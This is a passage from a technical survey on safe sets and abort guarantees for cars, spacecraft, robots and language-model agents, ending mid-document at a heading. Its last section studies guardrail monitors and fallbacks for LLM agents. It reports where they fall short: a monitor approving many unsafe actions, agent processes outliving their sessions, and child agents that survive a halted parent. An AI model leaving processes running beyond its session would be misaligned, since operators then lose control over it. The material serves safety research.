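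This helps the system a little at every step. Suppose the grid for the braking car has a point every 5 metres and every 5 m/s, and each step lasts a second. The car is doing 20 m/s at 30 metres from the wall, so it cannot stop in time. In the first second of full braking it slows to 15 m/s and covers 17.5 metres, which leaves 12.5. The algorithm may round this up to the grid point at 15 metres. The next second would leave 2.5 metres, which it rounds up to 5. The third and fourth seconds would each end 2.5 metres beyond the wall, and it rounds both up to 0, where the car comes to rest. The four roundings add the 10 metres that the car lacked, so the algorithm classifies the state as safe.

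If the algorithm rounded down instead, it would require 50 metres at 20 m/s, although 40 are enough. With grid points every metre, rounding up would accept 38 metres and rounding down would require 42. Both methods approach 40 metres as the grid becomes finer, but only rounding down is safe, because its error is to require too much distance rather than too little.

Liniger and Lygeros say the enlargement usually produces an outer approximation. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), the computed set can even be neither an inner nor an outer approximation, with errors in both directions. In either case, the set may include unsafe states.

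Liniger and Lygeros handled the rounding error for their model racing cars by treating it as a disturbance that an opponent controls. If two states in the same grid cell are r apart, and one step can multiply their distance by at most L, the method has to allow for an error of L·r. This makes the computed set smaller when the grid is coarse. About 35% of the grid points on the track belonged to the ordinary computed kernel, almost regardless of the spacing, while the share in the robust version was lower and rose towards that figure as the grid became finer.

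A car could also leave the track and return between two time steps, so Liniger and Lygeros discarded every action whose path left the track at any moment during the step.

The main limit on grids is their size. With 100 points for each state variable, the number of points grows like this:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory at one bit per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1.25 kilobytes |
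| 4 | 100 million | 12.5 megabytes |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 125 gigabytes |
| 8 | 10 quadrillion | 1,250 terabytes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 125 billion terabytes |

Twelve variables describe a drone's position, its orientation and the rates at which both change. Software usually has no continuous variables to divide into a grid, but it also has too many states to check one by one, since 300 yes-or-no facts allow about 10⁹⁰ of them.

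In the racing study, Liniger and Lygeros simplified a six-variable car model by replacing its three velocities with a list of 129 steady ways of driving, such as going straight at 2 m/s. This left three continuous variables, but the coarse grid still had 65,528,130 points. Reducing the spacing from 4 cm to 3 cm raised the number to 157,284,540.

### Measuring how safe a state is

The removal algorithm gives a yes-or-no answer for each state. A *value function* gives a number. Let g(x) be the distance from x to the failure set, positive inside K and negative outside it. The value of a state is the smallest distance that the system will ever have to failure if the controller does as well as it can:

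V(x) = sup over controls of min over t ≥ 0 of g(x(t)).

("Sup" means the maximum, or the limit if no control attains it.) A state with negative value is doomed. Under the technical conditions that make the kernel closed, the kernel is the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0. This approach is called *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*.

For the braking car, let g be the gap to the wall, and let the model carry on past the wall so that the gap can become negative. The smallest gap under full braking is

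V(d, v) = d − v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s on the wet road, a car 50 metres away has a value of 10, because it can stop with 10 metres to spare. At 30 metres the value is −10. The boundary V = 0 is the braking parabola.

In discrete time the worst moment is either now or later, so

V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}.

A computer can start with V = g and apply this equation repeatedly. The value of a state never rises from one round to the next, and after n rounds the states with V ≥ 0 are exactly those left by n rounds of the removal algorithm. Stopping the computation early therefore makes states look safer than they are.

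In continuous time the same reasoning leads to a partial differential equation:

min{g(x) − V(x), max over u of ∇V(x)·f(x, u)} = 0.

The gradient ∇V(x) points in the direction of the fastest increase in safety, so ∇V(x)·f(x, u) is the rate at which action u changes the value. The equation requires that the best action never lower the value and that the value never exceed the present distance to failure. On the car's parabola, this condition reduces to the calculation that showed that full braking is the only permitted action. When there are disturbances, the controller has to assume that they respond in the worst possible way, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the value by adding an opponent with a non-anticipative strategy.

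Programs usually solve the equation on a grid, so this approach also becomes impractical in high dimensions. The numerical solution also introduces errors. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* describes a grid method that avoids these errors. At any resolution, it yields an inner approximation of the set of states that can reach a target without failing on the way. If the target is a rest set, this is an inner approximation of the abortable set.

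### Shapes instead of grids

For linear systems, a computer can store a whole set as a shape. One popular choice is the *zonotope*, which consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ called generators. It contains every point

c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₚgₚ with each λ between −1 and 1.

Two perpendicular generators give a rectangle, and adding a third gives a hexagon. A linear system turns a zonotope into another zonotope, which the computer can find just by multiplying the centre and the generators by a matrix. A 12-dimensional zonotope with 50 generators takes 612 numbers to store.

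Mitchell and colleagues fix the directions of the generators in advance. An optimizer then chooses the centre and the length of each generator, making the lengths as large as possible while keeping the set inside K for T steps. In a test, the state rotated around the centre of a square, so the correct answer was the largest circle that fits inside. With more generators, the computed shape could match the circle more closely, and every run took less than three seconds. Mitchell and colleagues also applied the method to a six-dimensional quadrotor model.

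The result is an inner approximation of the finite-horizon kernel, which is itself an outer approximation of the viability kernel. A state in the set is guaranteed to be safe for T steps, but failure may be unavoidable after that. The rotating system avoids this problem because its path repeats. In general, one must also show that the system returns to the set or ends in another set where it can stay.

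Wetzlinger and Althoff use such a final set for a 12-dimensional quadrotor model. Their target is a region in which a known controller can keep the drone forever, and they compute states from which the drone can reach it within a second despite disturbances. Three versions of the calculation took 6.3 seconds in total. Their algorithm doesn't check for obstacles on the way, so a plan to abort a flight would also need an obstacle check. The target is not a rest set, because a hovering drone is safe only while its controller works.

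A set-based method took 0.11 seconds to find the states in a four-dimensional pursuit game where a collision was unavoidable. A grid program took 2.4 seconds with 15 points per variable and 197 seconds with 35. The finer grid had about thirty times as many points and took about eighty times as long.

The gap between this method and a grid widens as the number of variables grows. For a line of trucks with three variables each, Wetzlinger and Althoff computed an inner approximation of the states that could reach a target within two seconds. This took 0.22 seconds for 15 variables, 2.2 seconds for 99 and 22 seconds for 300. A simpler calculation, of the unsafe states at a single moment, took 84 seconds for 2,001 variables. The amount of computation grows at most as the number of variables to the power 4.5, so doubling the variables multiplies it by at most about 23, whereas on a grid it squares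 the number of points.

These methods require the system to be linear, or close enough to linear that the modeller can treat the remaining error as a disturbance. That can work for a drone near hovering, but not for a program that decides whether to delete a backup. A single convex shape also cannot represent a road that passes an obstacle on both sides.

### Learning the value function

Another way to avoid the grid is to train a neural network to estimate V from sampled states. The one-step equation for V is awkward to learn from because it has many solutions. For example, if no state has a distance to failure below −100, then V = −100 everywhere satisfies it. Repeated updates can therefore settle on different answers depending on where they start. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) attributes this to the update not being a *contraction*,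 an operation that brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor.

The usual remedy is the *discounted safety Bellman equation*, which Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019. With V defined as above, it is

V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))},

where γ is a number slightly below 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. The update is now a contraction, so there is only one solution, and it approaches the original value as γ approaches 1.

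For any γ below 1, the discounted value is at least as high as the true one, because a failure in the distant future counts for less. Suppose the distance to failure is 10 for the next n steps, and then, whatever the agent does, it becomes −10 forever. The true value is −10, but the discounted value is 10 − 20γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive if the failure is at least 69 steps away, so even a network that had learned the equation perfectly would classify the state as safe. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the discounted value negative for failures up to 692 steps away, but the same error occurs for later ones.

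Discounting does less harm when the agent learns how to abort. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value that gives credit only when the system first reaches a base set without having failed. In a deterministic system, the value is βᵏ if the system arrives after k steps, for some β below 1, and zero if it never arrives. If β is 0.9 and the base set is the rest set, the cloud agent with four servers and $100 has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With $90, its value is zero. Discounting lowers the value of a slow abort, but only an impossible abort has a value of zero, so in a deterministic system the states with positive value are exactly the abortable ones. If chance affects the outcome, a positive value means only that the abort may succeed.

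A third way to learn is to penalize failure. Massiani and colleagues prove that some finite penalty is always large enough, assuming there is a single deadline by which every doomed state has failed, whatever the agent does. The penalty grows exponentially with this deadline. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the agent discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9, their formula gives a sufficient penalty of about 23 for a deadline of 10 steps and about 420,000 for 100 steps. Such large penalties can make training unstable or discourage the agent from exploring.

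With a large enough penalty, every state in the kernel has a higher value than any state outside it, so a threshold on the value function can separate the two. This guarantee fails if the designer accepts some risk. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, the agent is allowed only a small probability of failure. The only penalty that makes the right policy optimal also makes every other policy equally good, including the one that always fails.

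All these results concern exact solutions. Massiani and colleagues leave approximation errors aside, but a trained network has errors in both directions. Wetzlinger and Althoff say that one network trained to output the value function scales better but loses all safety guarantees.

### Certifying states with backup maneuvers

A state is safe if at least one plan works from there. A computer can therefore simulate a short list of emergency plans from a given state and accept the state if any of them avoids failure and ends at rest. This method needs no grid, and leaving a plan off the list can only make the accepted set smaller.

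In *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a single plan for a seven-joint robot arm, which is to brake every joint as hard as possible. A state counts as safe if the arm then stops without hitting itself or an obstacle. They calculate separate safe sets for self-collisions, obstacles and joint limits, then take the states that belong to all three. Combining safe sets can fail because each constraint may need a different action. Here the same braking satisfies all three, so the combination is sound as long as the motors can brake every joint fully at once.

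Simulating the stop can take too long while the arm is moving, so Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the arm would hit itself while stopping. They labelled 3 million states by simulation, and the network classified 99.27% of its test states correctly. Because it makes some errors, a safe stop is no longer guaranteed. They also tuned the network to recognize as many safe states as possible, which reduces false alarms but not the number of unsafe states it misses.

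Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, measured how often an ordinary check of a vehicle's current state fails to detect that a collision is already unavoidable. They sampled 12,000 states of a simulated vehicle around an obstacle, varying its speed, heading and amount of skidding. From each state, they simulated 22 maneuvers over 1.5 seconds. Eighteen combined one of three levels of braking with one of six ways of steering, and the other four were swerves at full throttle.

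The vehicle was already touching the obstacle in 8.57% of the states. Adding the states from which no maneuver avoided it raised the unsafe share to 10.95%. So in 2.60% of the states that looked safe from the vehicle's position alone, a collision was already unavoidable. This share was 0.34% at speeds below 1 m/s and 4.37% above 4 m/s, which is consistent with the braking parabola.

With only one maneuver, the method rejected 6.53% of apparently safe states. This share fell to 2.61% with eighteen maneuvers and then hardly changed, so adding more of the same kind would probably have led the method to accept few additional states.

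Vamsi and colleagues call their safe set an inner approximation of the viability kernel, but this is true only under two conditions. First, each maneuver has to end in a state where the vehicle can stay safe. They report that the results did not change beyond half a second because every maneuver had brought the vehicle to rest by then. But a full-throttle swerve does not end at rest, so if a swerve is the only safe maneuver from a state, safety is guaranteed for only 1.5 seconds. Second, the simulation has to be accurate. Theirs used a neural network that had learned how the vehicle moves, and the network for their racing tests had a median error of 8.5 cm in the vehicle's position after one second.

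They then trained a second network to predict the labels, so that a filter could use them during driving. The network misclassified 1.70% of the unsafe states near obstacles as safe. Requiring a higher score to accept a state reduced this to 0.076%, and a still higher threshold reduced it to zero on the test data. They used this last threshold, which makes errors rare but can't rule them out for untested states.

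The filter helped on simulated race tracks. At 4 m/s, the planner alone crashed or left the track on 12 of 200 new layouts. With the filter, it did so on none and finished 169 runs instead of 168, but the number of runs in which the car got stuck rose from 20 to 31. An older filter with a mathematically derived safety rule had 70 unsafe runs, because the rule was for a simpler car whose tyres never skid, so its guarantee did not apply to the simulated car.

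### Which results can be trusted

If the model is correct, the main methods compare as follows:

| Method | Guaranteed inner approximation? |
|---|---|
| Removal algorithm on a finite system | only when it has finished |
| Growth algorithm on a finite system | yes, after any number of rounds |
| Saint-Pierre's grid method | no, correct only in the limit |
| Grid with rounding errors as a disturbance | yes |
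| Value function on an ordinary grid | no, correct only in the limit |
| Zonotopes for linear systems | yes, if the system can stay safe after the last step |
| Learned value functions and failure penalties | no |
| Simulated backup maneuvers | yes, if each ends in a state known to be safe |
| Network trained to imitate such simulations | no |

A learned set without a guarantee can still be a good starting point for finding one that has a guarantee. In a finite system, one can delete any states outside K from the learned set, then run the removal algorithm on it instead of on K. Whatever remains is controlled invariant and lies inside the true kernel, however poor the learned set was. The algorithm does not restore states that the network wrongly left out, but this only reduces the agent's freedom of action.

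*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) applies this idea to value functions that are nearly right. Its method, HJ-PATCH, updates only some of the states in each round, so it can avoid recomputing the whole grid. If the updates converge and the surroundings don't change, the result is the viability kernel of the starting set, to within the grid's resolution. Until then, the set may contain states from which failure is unavoidable.

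## Abort safety in spacecraft, vehicles and robots

Spacecraft engineers and roboticists have long computed abortable sets, though they rarely use that name. A spacecraft approaching a space station must be able to break off its approach if its thrusters fail, and a factory robot must be able to stop before it touches a worker. The methods differ in where an abort ends, what has to keep working until then, and how long the system stays safe afterwards.

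### Passive and active safety in orbit

When one spacecraft (the chaser) approaches another (the target) and switches off its thrusters, it continues along its orbit, which may lead into the target. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (Starek, Schmerling and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways a chaser can be safe after a failure. It is *passively safe* if it will miss the target without firing a thruster again. It is *actively safe* if it can avoid the target with the thrusters that still work.

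Let K be the states in which the chaser is outside a keep-out zone around the target. Passive safety for all time means the state is in the rest set S. Active safety means it is in the abortable set Capt(K, S), calculated with only the controls still available after a failure. The state must be in this abortable set for every failure that the designers want the mission to survive.

Passive safety covers the loss of every thruster and requires only one check per state. Active safety requires a check for each combination of failures. If a chaser has twelve thrusters and up to two may fail, there are 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 combinations. Starek and colleagues cite this as a reason much earlier work considered only passive safety, usually over a limited time. But passive safety also rules out states from which one small burn would have saved the mission.

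Close to the target, there may be no passively safe approach. NASA's convention for the International Space Station therefore divides an approach into two phases, according to *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (Ghezzi, Nurkanović and colleagues, 2025). Far from the station, a visiting spacecraft has to be passively safe. Within a certain distance, it only has to be actively safe for a number of thruster failures that the planners fix in advance.

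### An escape from every waypoint

Starek and colleagues designed a planner for low Earth orbit that routes a chaser spacecraft only through waypoints from which it can escape. To escape, the chaser coasts and then makes a single burn to enter a circular orbit that stays clear of the target. It remains there until, for example, ground controllers approve another attempt.

Orbital mechanics determines which circular orbits are safe. Let h be the chaser's height above the target's orbit, s its distance ahead of the target, and n the rate at which the target circles the Earth, in radians per second. At close range and without thrust, the motion in the plane of the orbit approximately satisfies

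h″ = 3n²h + 2ns′ and s″ = −2nh′.

On a circular orbit h is constant, so the first equation gives s′ = −(3/2)nh. A chaser above the target therefore falls behind it by 3πh per revolution, and a chaser below it pulls ahead. When h is 35 metres, the drift is about 330 metres per revolution.

In the simulations, the keep-out zone reached 35 metres above and below the target and 50 metres ahead and behind. The rest set consists of circular orbits at least 35 metres higher or lower than the target's, where the chaser passes over or under the zone with its thrusters off. On a circular orbit closer in height, the chaser eventually drifts into the zone. If it starts out drifting away, it first has to lap the target, which would take roughly 25 years at a height difference of 34 metres.

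Starek and colleagues use only stable resting places, so their planner leaves out some others where a chaser could rest. According to the equations, a chaser 100 metres behind the target on exactly the same orbit would stay there forever. But this position is unstable, like the upright pendulum with its motor off. If the chaser's orbit were one metre too low, it would gain about 9 metres on the target per revolution and enter the keep-out zone after five or six revolutions.

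Some other planners end an abort on an orbit with the same period as the target's. Seen from the target, the chaser then follows the same closed loop on every revolution. In the equations above, this requires s′ = −2nh, and the loop is an ellipse twice as long as it is high. A loop that reaches 40 metres above and below the target and 80 metres ahead and behind would go round the keep-out zone indefinitely without thrust. But the periods have to match closely, since any difference makes the loop drift along the orbit.

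For each waypoint, a computer has to confirm that the working thrusters can deliver the escape burn without making the chaser spin or hitting the target with exhaust. The simulations allowed for any two thrusters failing to fire. The result does not depend on when the chaser arrives, so the computer can run these checks before the mission.

One simulated approach to a satellite modelled on Landsat 7 used 2,000 waypoints. The finished route required speed changes totalling 0.81 m/s, compared with 0.64 m/s for a route that ignored the constraints. Planning took one to five seconds, excluding preparation, on a computer not available for use on spacecraft.

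Saving fuel can interfere with the chaser's escapes. If a thruster fails between two waypoints, the chaser is supposed to complete the current leg and escape from the next waypoint. Each leg ends with one burn and the next begins with another, so merging the two saves fuel. But the chaser then never has the exact velocity for which the computer checked the escape, so the escape needs an extra burn, which the computer also has to check.

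The circular orbits are safe forever only in a model without air drag and other disturbances. Until the escape burn ends, the chaser also depends on its remaining thrusters and the software that fires them. If the software crashes before then, an actively safe chaser may hit the target, but a passively safe one will not.

### Six hours near the Moon

In *Projection-Free Computation of Robust Controllable Sets with Constrained Zonotopes*, Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano (2024) planned a spacecraft's approach to the Lunar Gateway, a proposed space station in an elongated orbit around the Moon. The spacecraft's state has six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity, and it can fire its thrusters every 20 minutes.

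In their failure model, the main thrusters fail and the spacecraft has to use backup thrusters with a tenth of the normal thrust. Each burn can then change the spacecraft's velocity by at most 3.3 cm/s along each axis. The burn may be off by up to 1.7 cm/s, enough to move the spacecraft 20 metres by the next burn, and position measurements may be wrong by up to a metre. After a failure at any step of the approach, the spacecraft must be able to stay outside a cube 200 metres wide around the station for 18 steps, or six hours, despite these errors.

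The region outside a cube is not convex, so Vinod and colleagues cover it with six overlapping regions, one beyond each face. For each region they compute the states from which the damaged spacecraft can stay there for all 18 steps. They start with the region itself, as the set of acceptable final states, and work backwards, repeating three operations:

1. Shrink the set, so that no error can push the spacecraft out of it.
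2. Enlarge it by the amount that the backup thrusters can correct.
3. Trace the motion back by 20 minutes and keep only the states in the region.

Vinod and colleagues store the sets as *constrained zonotopes*, which are zonotopes with extra equations that link the multipliers λ. Constrained zonotopes can represent any bounded convex shape with flat faces. Shrinking such a set exactly is hard, so they compute an inner approximation with a formula that may shrink the set too much but never too little.

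Computing the 385 of these 18-step sets that the approach required took 7.5 seconds. The planned route took the spacecraft from 3 km to 500 metres from the station in 200 minutes, with speed changes totalling 1.07 m/s. Vinod and colleagues simulated a failure at every step, with errors that pushed the spacecraft towards the station, and every abort stayed outside the cube. The method is cautious because each abort has to stay beyond a single face of the cube, even if the spacecraft could safely pass from one face to another.

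These aborts do not end in a rest set. The only condition on the final state is that the spacecraft is still outside the cube, so a collision in the seventh hour may already be unavoidable. The backup thrusters, sensors and software must also work for the whole six hours. Six hours may be long enough for people to repair the main thrusters or find a lasting escape, but the calculation does not guarantee it.

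### Landers and aircraft

A spacecraft descending to the surface of Mars on its rockets has no safe orbit to retreat to, so aborting means landing at a different site. Ghezzi and colleagues plan descents through regions from which the lander can still divert to another site. Their planner favors time in these regions but weighs it against fuel use and flight time, so the lander may spend part of the descent with only its original site within reach.

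In an aircraft, the pilot may be unable to carry out the abort. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to recover. At the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, saving the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

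This system is a safety filter with one backup maneuver, and it works without the pilot's cooperation. But the maneuver does not lead to a rest set, because an aircraft in level flight still needs a pilot or an autopilot.

### Robots that stop before contact

Roboticists use "passive safety" differently from spacecraft engineers. They call a robot passively safe if it is never moving when it collides with something. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that a broad class of controllers has this property. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion.

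In their model, the controller may always brake, and a stationary robot may stay where it is. The controller may accelerate along a new curve only if the distance to every obstacle is greater than

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)).

Here v is the robot's speed, b the braking it can rely on, A its acceleration, V the top speed of the obstacles and ε the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the usual stopping distance. The second is how far an obstacle can approach while the robot brakes. The third allows for the robot accelerating until its next decision and so taking longer to stop.

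For example, if a robot moves at 1 m/s, accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², and makes a decision every tenth of a second, it needs 0.71 metres of free space among stationary obstacles before it may accelerate. If the obstacles can move at 1 m/s, it needs 1.91 metres.

The proof shows that whenever the robot is moving, every obstacle is further away than the sum of the first two terms. If this is true at one decision, it stays true until the next, whichever permitted action the controller chooses. The result holds for all values of the symbols, so it covers many robots. It assumes that the robot starts at rest, that its brakes and reaction time are no worse than the model allows, and that no obstacle exceeds the speed V. Obstacles may change direction at any time, even to chase the robot. The basic version also assumes exact measurements, but Mitsch and colleagues proved other versions that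 allow for errors in sensors and motors.

For passive safety, Mitsch and colleagues exclude from K only collisions in which the robot is moving, so every stationary robot is in the robust rest set. A robot that stops in front of a truck therefore meets the requirement, even if the truck can no longer avoid it. If K excluded all collisions, a stopped robot would not be in the rest set, because somebody could still drive into it.

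To deal with this problem, they also proved a stronger property, *passive friendly safety*, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. It adds

V²/(2b₀) + τV

to the required distance, where b₀ is the braking that the obstacles can manage and τ is their longest reaction time. If the obstacles in the example can brake at 1 m/s² and react within half a second, the required distance rises from 1.91 to 2.91 metres. The robot's designers now have to know how well other vehicles brake. The proof also shows only that the other vehicle is able to stop in time, and its driver may still fail to brake.

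### Robot arms near people

Fujii and Pham (2023) apply a similar idea to industrial robot arms in *Time-Optimal Path Tracking with ISO Safety Guarantees*. They follow a method from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people. The method allows a person to touch the arm only when it is stationary.

The arm follows a fixed path, so the controller only has to decide how fast it moves. Before the arm starts, a program divides the path into several hundred points. For each point, it calculates which speeds at every earlier point still let the arm stop at the chosen point without exceeding its joint limits. Fujii and Pham call the results *stoppable sets*. Each one is the capture basin of a single target, the state of being at rest at the chosen point. Because the arm brakes along its planned path, it cannot swing into a table that the path avoids.

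While the arm is moving, the controller calculates how soon a person could reach each point on the rest of the path, based on the person's distance and top speed. It then picks the furthest stopping point for which the arm would reach every point on the way before the person could. Fujii and Pham prove that if the arm moved any faster, some movement by the person would lead to a collision with the arm while it was still moving. The proof assumes that the path is known in advance, that sensors track the distance to every person and moving object, and that nobody exceeds the assumed top speed.

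Fujii and Pham tested the method on a simulated six-joint arm with obstacles moving at 1.6 m/s. The preparation took 0.4 seconds on average, and each control cycle took no more than 6 milliseconds. The arm stopped before the obstacle touched it, and the method also worked with six obstacles moving in random directions. As a drawback, they note that an arm following a person along its path keeps speeding up and braking hard. To move more smoothly, it would have to go slower than safety alone requires.

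### What the definitions share

| Method | Where the abort ends | What must keep working | How long safety lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive safety in orbit | no abort needed | nothing | forever in principle, though engineers often check only a limited time |
| Starek and colleagues | circular orbit clear of the target | thrusters and software, until the escape burn is over | forever, without drag or other disturbances |
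| Vinod and colleagues | anywhere outside the cube | backup thrusters, sensors and software, throughout | six hours |
| Mitsch and colleagues | robot standing still | brakes and software, until the robot stops | forever, but others can still hit the robot |
| Fujii and Pham | arm standing still on its path | sensors, motors and software, until the arm stops | forever, but people can still walk into the arm |

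For the aborts that stay safe forever, engineers designed the system around a rest set. They either identified harmless orbits from the equations of motion or built machines that can stand still. The two robot methods also assume that a stopped machine stays where it is, so a real arm may need its brakes to hold it up when the power is off. The method of Vinod and colleagues has no rest set, and it is the only one in the table whose abort guarantee ends after a fixed time.

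All the methods also rely on a known range of failures and disturbances. Starek and colleagues allow for thrusters that fail to fire, but not for one that fails to shut off. Fujii and Pham use 1.6 m/s as a conservative speed for a person, so someone running at 3 m/s could reach the arm while it is still moving.

Finally, the dynamics are simple and well understood. A few numbers describe the position and speed of a spacecraft or robot, and the equations of motion contain quantities that engineers can measure, such as the strength of a brake. Engineers can also bound the remaining errors and include them as disturbances. A few seconds of computing can therefore guarantee hours of safety, provided that the real errors stay within those bounds.

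## Applying the model to language-model agents

Physics determines the state and dynamics of a spacecraft, but the designers of a software agent have to choose them, along with a list of actions and a definition of failure, before they can compute a safe set. This is easy for the agent that rents cloud servers, because a balance, a number of servers and a price describe everything that matters. It is much harder for an agent that can run commands, send emails and spend money.

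### Actions, dynamics and failure

A language model produces text, and other software turns the text into an effect. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, model the text and the effect separately. If a language model that drives a car answers "steer left", the agent's action is those two words, and the physical action is the turn of the wheel. The list of actions in a viability model also has to separate calls with different consequences, because deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database may use the same command followed by a different name.

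The dynamics describe what each tool call could do, but tool descriptions rarely give enough information to determine this. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, a tool can carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these labels don't specify how to reverse an action, who may reverse it, what that costs or how long it remains possible.

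Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes rather than wording. For a shopping assistant, the failure set might contain every bank balance below the owner's monthly living costs. A guardrail that checks only for dangerous phrases would not detect an agent spending the rent money on furniture.

### What the state has to include

The transcript of everything the agent has read and written is only part of the state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context from the changes it has made in the world. An operator can always roll back the context by cutting off the end of the transcript, but this does not reverse a payment the agent has made.

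For safe stopping, the state must also include whatever stays active after the agent halts, such as a deletion scheduled for midnight or a command that is still running. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a supervision system for agents on high-performance computers. During tests of the system, two agents each started a command that waited for input that never came. Their processes stayed alive for 941 and 1,461 seconds after the agents replied. The developers then changed the software so that each run ends its own background commands when it finishes.

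Some agents can also arrange future work. *Springdrift* (2026), a runtime for long-lived agents, lets an agent create and change its own scheduled jobs, including recurring ones. In *Quine* (2026), each agent is an operating-system process that can start child agents in the background. An operator who halts only the parent may leave the children running.

The effects of messages, payments and deletions last longer still. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that such effects often cannot literally be undone because the agent does not own what it changed. Of the 435 works in the survey, only 27 offered any way to roll back. Undoing one agent's work can also disturb others. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), it may require coordinating with every agent that was acting at the same time.

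### The three parts of a safety filter

A safety filter consists of a monitor that checks whether a proposed action keeps the system in the safe set, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action when the proposed one is not safe, and a rule that determines when the fallback takes over. For the car approaching a wall, the monitor compares the gap with the stopping distance, the fallback brakes fully, and the rule is to brake whenever the proposed action would leave too small a gap.

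The least restrictive rule lets the agent act freely until its next action would leave the safe set. The rule requires a fallback that works from every state in that set. If the fallback brakes at only half strength, the monitor has to use the longer stopping distance that results.

Pandya and colleagues observe that most guardrails for language models have a monitor but no fallback, so they can only refuse an unsafe action. If the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to steer can cause a crash.

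### Training a guardrail on consequences

Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard, a filter that works from text. The agent never has direct access to the true state, so they use a *latent state* z, a list of numbers that encodes the agent's recent observations and actions. Their *latent safe set* is a viability kernel with z in place of the true state. It contains every z from which some policy keeps the corresponding true state out of the failure set forever.

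To estimate this set, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Such a model normally scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) by how well it continues the text. Training turned these scores into safety values. In the driving task, the score for "steer left" became an estimate of how close the car would come to failure if it steered left now and as safely as possible afterwards. A negative score meant failure was unavoidable. The monitor checks the sign of the proposed action's score, and the fallback picks the action with the highest score.

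The model learned by trial and error in a simulator, using the discounted safety Bellman equation with γ = 0.99. For driving, Pandya and colleagues added a target, so that the car also had to reach the end of the road. The training took 66 hours on one graphics card.

The simulated car always moves at 10 m/s. Every half second, the model receives a written description of the car's position, the road's edges and two obstacles, and chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. In the first test, each policy drove the car by itself:

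| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on another model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Working from text instead of the true state therefore lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Even the filter with full information failed in 13.2% of runs. Some starting positions may have made failure unavoidable, since the car could not brake, but this filter also came from trial and error and may have made mistakes.

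The monitor was less reliable than these results suggest. Pandya and colleagues compared its decision on each proposed action with what happened if ReGuard's own fallback took over afterwards. The monitor approved 99% of the actions after which the fallback kept the car safe, but it also approved 44% of the actions after which the fallback failed.

That figure is the share of individual actions, so it does not mean that 44% of trips end in a crash. But it rules out a guarantee, because an inner approximation has to exclude every such action. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor's values are close to those of the filter with full information, but overestimate what ReGuard's fallback can do. The monitor has learned roughly whether an excellent driver could still avoid the obstacle, but the fallback drives less well than that. The researchers offer no formal guarantee, but suggest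 that statistical tests after training could provide one.

### The guardrail that stopped the simulation

In a second test, ReGuard supervised three Llama models of different sizes and took over only when its monitor predicted failure. Pandya and colleagues compared it with a retrained version of LlamaGuard, a classifier for unsafe text. The retrained version predicted whether the next action would cause a failure, and its only response was to stop.

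The stop-only guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it intervened. A real car would have continued at 10 m/s, and the guardrail could not have saved it. The stop-only guardrail also did not raise the share of trips that reached the goal, while ReGuard raised it for all three models.

Pandya and colleagues also gave the retrained LlamaGuard a fallback that could steer. This hardly improved the success rate, even with a fallback that had driven almost as well by itself as the filter with full information. The monitor checked only one step ahead, so it often triggered the fallback too late.

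Doing nothing was also unsafe in the shopping task. An agent had to bring a cart under $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. An agent that starts with ten $12 items must fail, because removing five leaves $60 worth. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small model ReGuard was made from succeeded with five.

In a third task, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver. Pandya and colleagues supplied the correct steering action, so ReGuard only had to persuade the driver to take it. Its advice reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who did the opposite of any advice that did not sound urgent, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%, which shows that a fallback that depends on a person can fail when that person does not follow it.

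### A certificate for every model behind the filter

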